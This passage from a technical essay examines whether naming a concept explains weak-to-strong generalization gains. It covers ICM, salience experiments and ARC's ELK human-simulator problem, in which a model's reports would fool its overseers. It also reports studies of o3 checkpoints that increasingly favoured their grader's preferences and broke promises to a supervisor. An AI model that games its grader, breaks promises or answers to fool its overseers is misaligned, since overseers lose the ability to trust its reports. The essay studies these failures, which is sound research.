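So far the name has always identified the right concept, but in practice it may not. For example, models that Canavan and colleagues prompted for truth picked up political leaning instead. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculate the loss this risk causes in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*

In the mathematical model, a task is a hidden list of d numbers. Each demonstration pairs an input with an output that depends on the list, plus random noise. A description is a guess at the whole list, and its precision c is higher when the true numbers lie closer to the guess. The value of a description is the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

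If little else is known about a task, a description that certainly concerns it is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations. With a precision of c = 100 and d = 5 hidden numbers, that is 106 demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task, it is worth only 4.7. Making the description more precise barely helps, because without demonstrations there is no way to tell whether it applies, and the best predictor's answers all have to account for the chance that it doesn't.

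Demonstrations can settle whether the precise but doubtful description applies. That description and a vague one that certainly applies are each worth 4.7 demonstrations at the start. After 100 demonstrations, the precise description is worth another 83.5, while the vague one is worth only 0.45. Nguyen and colleagues also consider a description that pins down three of the five numbers and gives no information about the other two, which is close to what a coarse specification does. Its value rises from 3.2 demonstrations to 44.0.

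A modest number of labels can confirm that a name applies, and the name can then contribute much more than it could alone, so names and labels are not simply substitutes. This depends on the label noise being random, as it is in their model. Labels from a supervisor with a consistent bias could just as easily confirm the wrong name.

A model also has to use the information in the name. When Nguyen and colleagues stated a description's precision and reliability in the prompt, every language model they tested relied far too little on highly precise descriptions if it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, most came close to the best possible predictor.

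### Finding a direction in a known space

A name usually narrows the search without identifying the concept exactly. Similarly, the student in Awano and Suzuki's theorem is given a small space that contains the concept, but is not given the concept's exact direction. The input has d dimensions, and the smaller space has s.

The student finds the direction from about s^(3/2) examples labelled by the weak model. Training the weak model takes about d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2) examples. Here p measures how well hidden the direction is, and when p is large, only complicated patterns in the labels reveal the direction. For d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, the student needs 10³ examples and the weak model needs 10¹⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms.

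The weak model in this comparison starts from the same s-dimensional space that the student learned in pretraining, so pretraining doesn't account for the whole difference. Without that space, the weak model would need d^(p−1) examples, or 10¹². The student has two other advantages. It generates its own training inputs, almost all of them inside the space, while the weak model's inputs are spread over all 10,000 dimensions. The training procedure also transforms the weak model's outputs in a way that makes the direction easier to detect.

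Awano and Suzuki ran a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional space. Within 10,000 steps, the student's neurons that started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary finetuning on the true reward, without the student's two advantages, had not finished learning the direction after 20 million steps.

The student's ability to generate relevant inputs bears on the circularity objection, because something has to keep the student on topic. With s = 100, the proof requires the share of off-topic inputs to be well under 10%. Awano and Suzuki suggest that generative finetuning on task-related text helps by keeping this share low, though they warn that it may also disturb the student's other skills. If they are right, the theorem already assumes something like a coarse specification, since the choice of text narrows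 the student to the topic before the weak labels determine which direction it takes.

The theorem only shows that the student's error falls to the weak model's level, so it does not establish that the student outperforms its teacher, even when the concept is easy to elicit. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the weak model in the sense that it learns the concept while keeping other skills the weak model never had.

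Other theory does show that a student can overtake its teacher without a salience intervention. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple networks in which the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 then becomes a student error of 0.01. The strong model differs from the weak one only in width, and it gets no hint about the concept. For some targets and stopping times, though, the improvement shrinks or disappears.

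### Weak answers as a guide to the right concept

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) takes picking out a concept more literally by representing the strong model as a mixture of concepts, each with a prior weight. The weak model uses the right concept, but badly.

The running example is a pirate persona, where a student should copy a small model's voice but not its mistakes. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model, Falcon-7B, answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. The right answer is Paul Newman.

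In Somerstep and colleagues' framework, a student trained with ordinary finetuning learns the weak answers' mistakes if it stays close to those answers, and keeps the wrong persona if it stays close to the original model. They prove that any compromise between the two leaves an error that more labels will not remove.

In a proposed method called refinement, developers put some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt. The strong model infers what they have in common and answers the remaining training questions. Developers then finetune it on these new answers. In the example, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate's voice and named Paul Newman.

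Their bound on the error after refinement includes this term for each wrong concept:

(prior weight of the wrong concept / prior weight of the right one) × e^(−mρ)

Here m is the number of weak examples in the prompt and ρ is how informative each one is. The term shrinks exponentially as m grows. It is the earlier Bayesian sum in another form, with the ratio as the prior odds and the exponential as the evidence. A system prompt can change the ratio, and Somerstep and colleagues include one as an optional part of the method.

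The bound gives another estimate of how many examples a name is worth. Improving the prior odds by 20 bits, a factor of about a million, has the same effect on the bound as adding 13.9 / ρ examples. If the noise in the answers has a variance of 1, that is about 500 examples when the weak model's version of the concept matches the right one perfectly, and about 2,000 when the overlap is only half. These figures come from an upper bound, so the real savings may be smaller, but they suggest that a name is worth more when the supervisor is weaker.

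In the earlier example, 25 weak labels were enough to lead the student away from the truth. Weak labels lead to the right concept here because the student has different hypotheses available. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the weak model's bias does not resemble any of the student's other concepts, so "a pirate who gets films wrong" is not an option. That assumption may be reasonable for a student choosing among personas it already has, but it is less safe for a very capable model, which may well be able to represent such a pirate, or a human rater's blind spots.

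In their experiments, the results of refinement mostly matched the theory. With weak answers from Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for pirate style after refinement. Training it through a chain of increasingly capable models gave a much lower content score, 3.8, and a slightly higher style score, 8.4. On mathematics problems, where the concept is harder to separate from the skill, refinement improved GPT-3.5 but brought GPT-4o-mini only limited gains.

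The researchers told the weak models, but not the students, to talk like pirates. The concept reached the students through the weak models' answers, so a concept's name can affect a student that never sees it.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, August 2025), proves that refinement also leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The results differ partly because the earlier theorem lets the number of weak examples in each prompt increase without limit, whereas the later analysis fixes that number and adds more questions. With a fixed number of examples, the student still gives some weight to wrong concepts each time it answers.

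The rest of the disagreement is about bias. The later paper drops the assumption that the supervisor's errors resemble no other concept, and allows for errors the student can't anticipate. If those errors make the right concept look unlikely, refinement can remain badly biased. So the earlier result is a best case, and the later one is a better guide when the supervisor's mistakes look like a different concept.

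The later paper also describes a procedure that does converge on the right answer in theory. It separates the concepts in each model's answers and matches each of the weak model's concepts to the nearest one from the strong model. The weak answers then determine only each concept's weight, and the strong model supplies the content. For the pirate task, the researchers sorted the strong model's answers into groups and finetuned the model on the group closest to the weak answers. It learned the persona without becoming less accurate, whereas refinement had transferred the persona only partly.

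This is the third reply in mathematical form, except that the choice is based on weak labels instead of being made by a person. It works only if each weak concept is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. The researchers call the procedure idealised and doubt it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### Whose knowledge a name draws on

A critic could accept these calculations and still object that a name is short only because the student already learned the concept from text that people wrote. On this view, the knowledge came from people, and counting the bits in the name leaves most of it out.

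A six-digit catalogue number can pick out one of a million items only if both sides have the catalogue. The measure that Donoway and colleagues use works in the same way. Alice has a set of labels and Bob has only the questions, but both start with identical copies of a model. Alice sends the labels in a code that gets shorter as the model gets better at predicting them. A label to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, while one with a probability of 0.5 takes a full bit. The length of the message therefore depends on what the shared model lacks and doesn't measure what the model already contains.

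If a model had not been trained on human text, a concept's name would be a meaningless string to it, and the designer would have to supply far more information to teach the concept. *Bits That Count* supports this with controlled experiments in which the amount of information needed depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

But the circularity objection is about the supervisor's knowledge, and the supervisor did not write the corpus. In the blog-post task, the model beat the annotators by using knowledge from the corpus that they lacked. Similarly, an overseer who asks whether code is "secure" draws on what thousands of programmers have written about particular flaws, even though the overseer has never read most of it.

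This answer fails when the supervisor's side wrote the text from which the model learned the concept. If developers train a model on documents about their principles and later name one of those principles in a prompt, the name draws on knowledge the developers supplied, so the objection applies in full.

Relying on the corpus also brings in people's mistakes, because a name means whatever the model learned from how people use it. "True" might therefore select something closer to "widely believed". Wentworth's worry that a network may learn the process behind its data instead of the intended concept applies to names as well as labels. A concept that nobody has written about has no short name. Somerstep and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that the right answers can be built from concepts the strong model already has, and they argue that the problem cannot be solved without some such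 assumption. For a concept the model does not already have, a designer would have to supply a definition or reliable labels, which requires the knowledge that the supervisor was supposed to lack.

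## Experiments on whether the name itself causes the gain

Researchers can test the fourth premise of the circularity objection by stating a different concept while keeping the model and the examples the same. If the extra gain depends on the designer's choice of concept, the result should change. If the result hardly changes, the designer's words cannot have caused the gain. Several groups have run parts of this test, but none has run all of it on a student trained on weak labels.

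### Keeping the name and scrambling the labels

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues studied which parts of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) account for its accuracy. ICM starts its search from a few examples with random labels, so they tested what such examples do on their own. They put a few in the prompts of pretrained Llama models, randomly labelled half True and half False, and asked the models about new cases. Random labels contain no information about the concept, so any improvement must come from something else, such as the content of the examples, the answer format or the wording of the claim.

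On the Alpaca chat-preference task, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of the accuracy with correctly labelled prompts. On the task of checking maths solutions, four randomly labelled examples added about 10 points, but accuracy stopped at about 61%, compared with about 68% with correct labels. On common misconceptions, four randomly labelled examples added about 13 points.

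The model's own answers could also provide most of the gain that came from correct labels. In bootstrapping, the model answers some questions unaided, and those answers become the solved examples in the next round of prompts. On maths, this took two rounds to help much. Combined with ICM's consistency rules, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correct ones, although leaked answers may have inflated the figure for misconceptions.

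So on these tasks the labels contributed little that the model could not supply itself. This doesn't show that the name contributed a lot, because Shrivastava and colleagues never changed it. Every Alpaca prompt included the claim that one reply was "more helpful and harmless" than the other. A pretrained model given two replies to a request might compare their helpfulness however the claim is worded. Testing this would require replacing "helpful and harmless" with "longer", or with a made-up word, and keeping everything else the same. The maths prompts provided even less of a name, since they contained only the question of whether a claim was true.

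Wen and colleagues, who devised ICM, ran a test that separates the designer's version of a concept from the model's. They took the benchmark's correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the labels from ICM. The ICM labels still worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that these labels were closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model benefits from a consistent version of its own concept, even where that version is wrong. A simpler explanation is that random errors have no pattern, which makes any set of examples harder to follow.

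Correct labels mattered more with a larger training set. They added 10 points when the set grew to about 30,000 examples. The label-free methods could not match that gain, and some collapsed as the model kept relabelling the examples it was learning from. Fixing one set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger set then brought no improvement over the small one. All of these methods had the same name in the prompt, so the name's contribution, if any, does not seem to grow with the number of unlabelled examples.

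There is also some informal testimony that names matter. A forum user replicating ICM commented on the post by Wen and colleagues that consistency and the "semantic anchors" for each dataset, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability. The comment gives no measurements, but the user also asked the system to explain its labelling after every 100 calls. On misconceptions, it described one group as factually correct and the other as myths. On everyday moral dilemmas, it settled on restraint and self-care versus assertiveness and duty. The user had been curious which moral direction it would find, so nobody seems to have asked for that division. A model's account of its own labelling is weak evidence of how it produced the labels, but the contrast is what we would expect if a name matters most where the data allow several natural divisions.

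### When the prompt names one concept and the data favour another

Canavan and colleagues tested such data directly in February 2026. For these experiments they used the pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which had to answer True or False without reasoning first. They compared several kinds of method:

- prompting, with no examples, with randomly labelled examples or with bootstrapped ones
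- linear probes fitted without labels, including contrast-consistent search (CCS) and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most
- a probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger
- a probe that combined the CCS objective with the easy labels
- ensembles that pooled 128 or 256 probes.

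As in the original CCS tests, the researchers used correct answers to choose which end of each label-free probe's direction meant "true".

In the first set of tests, the researchers gave one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths question and asked in the prompt which was "more correct". They then added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
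|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt mentioned a professor who gave the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution gained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The name, the model and the correct answers were the same in all three versions, so the name alone did not determine the result. But using a professor makes it harder to tell whether a model ignores the name, because in ordinary text a professor's answer is good evidence about which solution is correct. A model that follows the professor may be trying to judge correctness but relying on a bad source, which is a different failure from judging something other than correctness.

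The second set of tests avoids this problem by using data with two known concepts and changing which one the prompt names. Each statement in LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt described a statement as "politically left-wing", every method's answers agreed more with the stance labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When it described the statement as "factually correct", the answers still agreed more with the stance labels for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

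The results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The methods did well at judging whether comments were toxic. When the question was whether comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Canavan and colleagues stress in their March 2026 summary that the prompt clearly stated the concept they wanted.

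Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are simply more salient to the model than the competing concepts. This fits earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, whose probes sorted film reviews by the words "Banana" and "Shed". However, Canavan and colleagues infer salience from the same results it is supposed to explain. A small model might do badly on LIAR simply because it doesn't know whether a politician's claim about a budget is accurate. It must have some of this knowledge, though, since the PCA ensembles came closer to the factual labels than to the political ones. The ban on reasoning may also have weakened the name's effect, since language models in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues relied far too little on precise descriptions when they had to answer immediately.

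Although more answers followed politics than the truth, the words "factually correct" could still have shifted many answers towards the truth. Premise 4 is about the size of that shift, which a comparison of which concept won does not measure.

Even so, these results weaken the objection where it seemed strongest. On the LIAR test, most of the methods sort the statements mainly by politics even when the prompt asks for something else. The words "politically left-wing" therefore explain little of the methods' success on the political version, although a critic who saw only that version could have said that the designer supplied the concept by writing them. It is just as doubtful that the name explains success on any other task where the named concept is also the most salient one, which may include helpfulness on Alpaca.

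Unfortunately, to the extent that the gain doesn't depend on the designer's knowledge, the designer can't control it either. If a designer asks for truth and the model picks up political leaning instead, the designer hasn't passed on any knowledge but also hasn't made the model truthful.

A longer description may not restore control. In another experiment, the model had to judge whether a sequence of ten computer commands was suspicious. The prompt included a checklist telling it to ignore comments and variable names and to flag obfuscated commands, unexplained text and anything encoded. Canavan and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were safe and half malicious, partly because of salient features such as length. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75,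 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every safe sequence above every malicious one. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This probe used the same checklist as the other methods, but it also had correct labels on a subject unrelated to computer security.

For the larger model, the word "true" also had a political meaning. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the liberal opinions correct when it was run on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions that have no objective answer.

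### What weak labels could add

Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, not finetuning on weak labels, though they note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence objectives similar to the ones they studied.

Weak labels might work better than a name on data like LIAR, where political stance is a distractor. Suppose a supervisor judges factual correctness with 70% accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to politics. The hypothesis "label by truth" then matches 70% of the labels, while "label by political stance" matches only 50%. By the same calculation as for random errors among a million concepts, each label favours truth by 0.119 bits on average. If political stance starts with a 20-bit advantage, about 170 weak labels would cancel it.

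This works only if the supervisor's errors are independent of the distractor. A human fact-checker with political sympathies would produce labels that match stance more than half of the time. If stance matched 70% of them too, the labels would fit both readings equally well, and only the name and the student's prior would determine which one the student learned. The probe experiments don't show which of these situations a finetuned student would face.

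### Changing the description around finetuning

A few experiments have varied the description given to a model before or during finetuning. *Inoculation Prompting* finetuned models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave in unrelated conversations. With the same training examples, a prompt that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented this, while one that only mentioned being "evil" was somewhat less effective.

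Another result from the same paper separates a name from the knowledge behind it. The researchers first finetuned a model to expect that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation prompt, although it does not mention Spanish. It could have had this effect only because the researchers had already taught the model to associate Bob with Spanish.

The 2026 study closest to a full test is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In its main experiments, the model assigns trading runs to crews in an invented world. One copy of the model was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules on which crews qualify and whose turn it is. Another was first trained on documents about dispatchers who always minimise cost. Both copies were then finetuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which the correct crew under the charter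 was always also the cheapest.

In test cases where the two motives conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The finetuning examples could not have caused that difference, so the descriptions did. Premise 4 is therefore true of at least some interventions.

But the descriptions contained far more than names. They totaled 190 million tokens (word fragments), including the unrelated text mixed in with them, and the charter documents included many worked examples. The charter was also fictional, so the model knew nothing about it except what the designer taught. The circularity objection is right about such a case, so the case is a poor guide to interventions that rely on a concept the student already has.

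In the same study, a few examples could overturn a description. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they favoured neither. This resembles the earlier calculation in which 25 consistently biased labels erased a 20-bit head start. Most of the conditions had only one training run.

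In conversation, the copy that had switched to low prices seemed unchanged. Its answers showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. The copy had stopped acting on the name, but a designer who checked whether the name had worked by asking the model about it would have been reassured.

The effect also depends on the type of finetuning. With a different model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when training used demonstrations, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning without reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an even weaker effect. The researchers trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. Although the concepts were opposites, the two versions did not differ substantially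 on realistic chat and agent tests. Effects did appear on questions close to the documents, but they tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

### Counting the labels that a description replaces

None of these studies varies both the description and the number of weak labels, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Such a study could measure its result with the method from *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), which plots accuracy against the number of correct labels for models with and without a prompt. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the number of labels that the prompt saves.

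One control replaced meaningful answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Any remaining advantage could not have come from the meaning of the answer words.

| Task | Labels saved by the full prompt | Labels saved with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
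| CB (a small dataset similar to MNLI) | 90 | 12 |
| RTE (another dataset similar to MNLI) | 282 | −122 |

On MNLI, the prompt kept nearly all of its benefit when the answer words were meaningless, but on CB and RTE it lost most or all of it. Rewording the prompt usually made less difference than rerunning the training. So a prompt can save thousands of labels for reasons that have little to do with the words a designer might expect to matter. The experiment used one 355-million-parameter model and only correct labels, and it never gave the model a wrong description.

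Fuller descriptions have had mixed results. In the closest comparison, *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade students' answers with either a rubric written for each question or up to five graded examples per label. Rubrics did better than many examples on two datasets, by about 8% and 10%, but tied for the worst result on a third.

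An experiment that settled the point for weak supervision would combine these designs. Civil Comments would be a suitable dataset, because it has labels for several competing qualities. With sexual explicitness as the intended concept, the student would get one of five descriptions:

| Description | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The comment, followed by a space for a label |
| Vague name | "This comment is inappropriate" |
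| Wrong name | "This comment is toxic" |
| Right name | "This comment is sexually explicit" |
| Full rubric | The right name, with a page on what counts and how to decide hard cases |

Researchers would finetune a student with each description on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 weak labels from each of two equally accurate supervisors, one that makes random errors and one that tends to confuse explicitness with toxicity. With four repetitions, that makes 120 training runs, compared with 1,892 in the 2021 study. The researchers would have to choose every setting and stopping point without looking at correct labels.

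To measure how much a description helps, they would also train students without one on the same weak labels plus a growing number of correct ones. If a student given the right name and 1,000 weak labels reaches 80% accuracy, and a student without the name needs 300 additional correct labels to match it, then the name helps as much as those 300 labels.

Using the wrong name tests premise 4. If the wrong name lowers accuracy while the right name raises it, the choice of concept matters. If both names help equally, the gain comes from something they share, such as the answer format or the hint that the task is about offensive comments.

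The rubric tests the objection's conclusion, because writing a rubric takes detailed judgement that a supervisor may lack. If the rubric replaces 3,000 correct labels and the name replaces only 50, most of the benefit depends on the designer's knowledge of particular cases. If the name replaces nearly as many labels as the rubric, a coarse specification is enough, and the student must be supplying the detail.

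Varying the number of weak labels would show how long either effect lasts. If the supervisor's errors are random, a student given enough labels should find the concept without help, so the descriptions should matter less. If the supervisor confuses explicitness with toxicity, the right name's advantage could also disappear, but because more labels lead every student towards the supervisor's mistake.

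## What follows for tasks that humans cannot judge

Researchers have mostly tested salience interventions on questions that people can already answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. On these tasks, an intervention mainly saves labelling work. It would matter more on tasks that nobody can judge, but there researchers have no correct labels for scoring a student. What the circularity objection implies for such a task depends on what people know about the concept involved. There are three possibilities:

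- People can name the concept but can't tell which things fall under it. An overseer may understand the question "Is this million-line program safe to run?" and have no way to answer it.
- The name also fits what people believe, which the model can predict just as well. A model that calls a medical treatment effective may be reporting what the treatment does or what doctors think it does.
- People have no name for the concept. A ship's surgeon in 1747 could not have asked whether a sailor's diet contained enough vitamin C.

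A task can change category as models improve. The question about the program becomes as ambiguous as the medical one once a model can predict what a code reviewer would say.

### A name that people can't apply

An overseer who asks whether a program is safe knows roughly what would make it unsafe, such as deleting files, leaking passwords or letting an intruder in. The question has a definite answer, but finding it may be impossible in practice. A program with 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ configurations, and it could misbehave in any of them.

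The designer did not know whether this program was safe, so the model's answer can't simply repeat the designer's knowledge. This holds even if the objection is right that the designer needed the concept to write the prompt and that a prompt about something else might have produced worse answers. The reply that naming a concept is easier than labelling examples is strongest in cases like this. The blog-post task, where a model beat people at a question they understood, is a small example.

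The other two replies are less direct. A designer could train the model on programs and security reports without naming any concept, but the weak labels would have to separate safety from everything else in those texts, and people may judge huge programs too poorly for that. Inspecting the model's features seems more promising, because inspectors can work with short programs. If a feature is active on every ten-line example with a known security hole, they can recognise what it stands for. They would still have to assume that it means the same thing in a million-line program.

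Some other concept may also be more salient to the model than the named one, as political stance was for most methods on LIAR. If the model responded mainly to how tidy and well commented the code was, overseers who couldn't judge the program might not notice.

### The human simulator

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described the problem of a name that also fits people's beliefs. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but people who see only the predicted footage can't detect it.

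Suppose the cameras are watching a diamond in a vault. People train an extra component, called a reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- A direct translator finds whatever in the model's internal state tracks the diamond and puts it into words.
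- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when people are fooled. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers yes.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later post about the same problem, treats the model's picture of the world and the human's each as a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human simulator translates only the observations from the model's network to the human's, then fills in everything else, including the diamond, by reasoning as the human would. ARC considers learning to map between the two pictures the core difficulty.

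Better labels don't solve this. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that if the labellers never make a mistake, training doesn't favour a model that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner thinks is true. If they do make mistakes, the labels favour the second model, the simulator. Suppose the labellers are right 95% of the time and the simulator can predict 99% of their labels. By the same calculation as for a biased supervisor, each label favours the simulator by about 0.2 bits, so roughly 100 labels cancel a 20-bit head start for the truth.

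Rewording the question may not help either. If someone asks whether the diamond is really there, regardless of what the camera shows, the simulator still outputs "yes" because that is what a fooled observer would answer.

The objection understates the problem for these tasks in one way. It holds that the extra gain is knowledge the supervisor's side already had, but a perfect human simulator has no gain over human judgement and repeats people's mistakes. The replies to the objection don't help much. The name "secure code" fits both code that is secure and code that an expert would call secure, and extra training on human text teaches a model about people's beliefs as well as about the world. A supervisor can tell the two readings apart only where people are wrong. There may also be more than two readings, since a capable model could represent many other agents.

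People could fail to recognise a simulator by testing how easily it adapts to other tasks, such as predicting human behaviour. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to such tests, a simulator scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to anything else. Favouring simpler models in training may not help either, because if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, even the scrambled simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator. This is a worst-case argument, and it does not show that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator.

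### Why imitation may get easier

In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because the students were trained to match the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The pattern was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it did not depend on stopping training early.

This is good news only if human supervisors' errors are as hard to copy as a small model's, and Burns and colleagues warn that they probably aren't. Their student models had learned to predict human writing, not the mistakes of small language models, so imitating the supervisor may not have been a salient option. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. More capable students could then copy their human supervisors more closely, reversing the trend with size.

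The experiment that added the supervisor's verdict to every question is an extreme version of this. Plain training lost almost all its gain, and so did the confidence term, the best method in the study. The confidence term had given a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it averaged 0.046 when the student could copy the verdict, although it still helped on several tasks.

There is also evidence that some training makes a model's behaviour depend more on the process that judges it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, when the grader rewarded something other than what users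 or developers wanted.

A model might treat a preference stated in a prompt as a test, so they changed its beliefs by finetuning instead:

1. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
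3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

The difference between the copies measures how much the model favors the grader's preferences. Using documents about the grader alone would have made the result harder to interpret, since a model might infer that users wanted the same style and adopt it for that reason.

Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and smaller or mixed on the other two. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change.

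Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents discussed honesty at length, and in the early version both reduced promise-breaking well below its level before this training. The researchers suspect the documents made honesty more salient whatever the grader rewarded. But in the late version, documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task left promise-breaking close to its original level. So making a concept salient may not be enough if the model has also learned that something else is rewarded.

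"What the developers want" and "what will score well" are related in the same way as "true" and "what people believe". Training can't separate them where they agree, and in this run more training moved the model towards "what will score well", which is not the concept its developers intended. This doesn't show that students will become human simulators, because the run used a grader instead of a person, and reinforcement learning instead of finetuning on weak labels.

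### Concepts whose content people dispute

This distinction is harder to draw for moral concepts, because it is unclear what a correct moral answer could be other than one people would accept after enough thought. Predicting people's judgements may then be a reasonable aim, but a designer who names the concept still has to decide whose judgements count.

The closest test comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who used ICM to elicit moral judgements without labels. But the people who built the datasets had already settled or removed most of the disputes. One of the two datasets, ETHICS, relied on English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. Its creators required strong agreement, such as four annotators out of five, and discarded ambiguous scenarios. ICM's high accuracy on the remaining cases doesn't show what the model would do where people disagree.

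Another test is closer to live disagreements. The researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted how often a model failed to affirm them. The failure rate was 12.0% for pretrained models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. ICM improved least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, on which people often disagree sharply.

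All the models did better when the claim was that a group *should* have a right rather than that it *has* one. The original wording is ambiguous because a model that denies that a group has some right may be accurately describing an unjust country, but the scoring counts this as bias. Some of ICM's improvement could therefore come from consistently reading "right" in the moral sense, which would be useful but isn't better moral judgement.

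A model's confidence doesn't reliably distinguish disputed questions from factual ones. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions. A good method would score the maths solutions very high or very low and the opinions in between, so almost all the variation in scores would come from the maths. The maths accounted for no more than 60% of the variation with any method, even those that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Aّ figure of 50% would mean that scores varied as much for the opinions as for the maths.

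The objection therefore applies differently to disputed concepts. The designer's choice of annotators, wording and examples can settle what "wrong" will mean, even though the word itself doesn't contain a verdict on each case. This influence may matter more than any fact the model contributes.

### Knowledge that no one has written down

Naming a concept works as well as it does partly because models are trained on so much text in which people use the name. Burns and colleagues call the resulting problem pretraining leakage. Their science questions, for example, very probably resemble questions in GPT-4's training data. If a future model gains knowledge through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns in raw data, that knowledge may be harder to elicit, and a name that worked on today's benchmarks might not work for it.

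Leakage can mean that the model has read the answers, or only that it has read many discussions of the concept. Wen and colleagues, who devised ICM, point out that the data they used to train an assistant was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it had surely read a great deal about what makes a reply helpful or honest. The results don't show that naming a concept would work if the model hadn't read such discussions.

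The best counter-evidence is the image recognition experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models. The DINO models had learned from images without class labels or text, so no one could have prompted them with a category name. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images to train a linear classifier on each DINO model's frozen activations, then tested it on another 10,000 images.

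| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, so weak labels can pick out categories that a model has learned without being given their names. This is evidence against the idea that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student having read human answers, and it rules out names as the cause of the gain.

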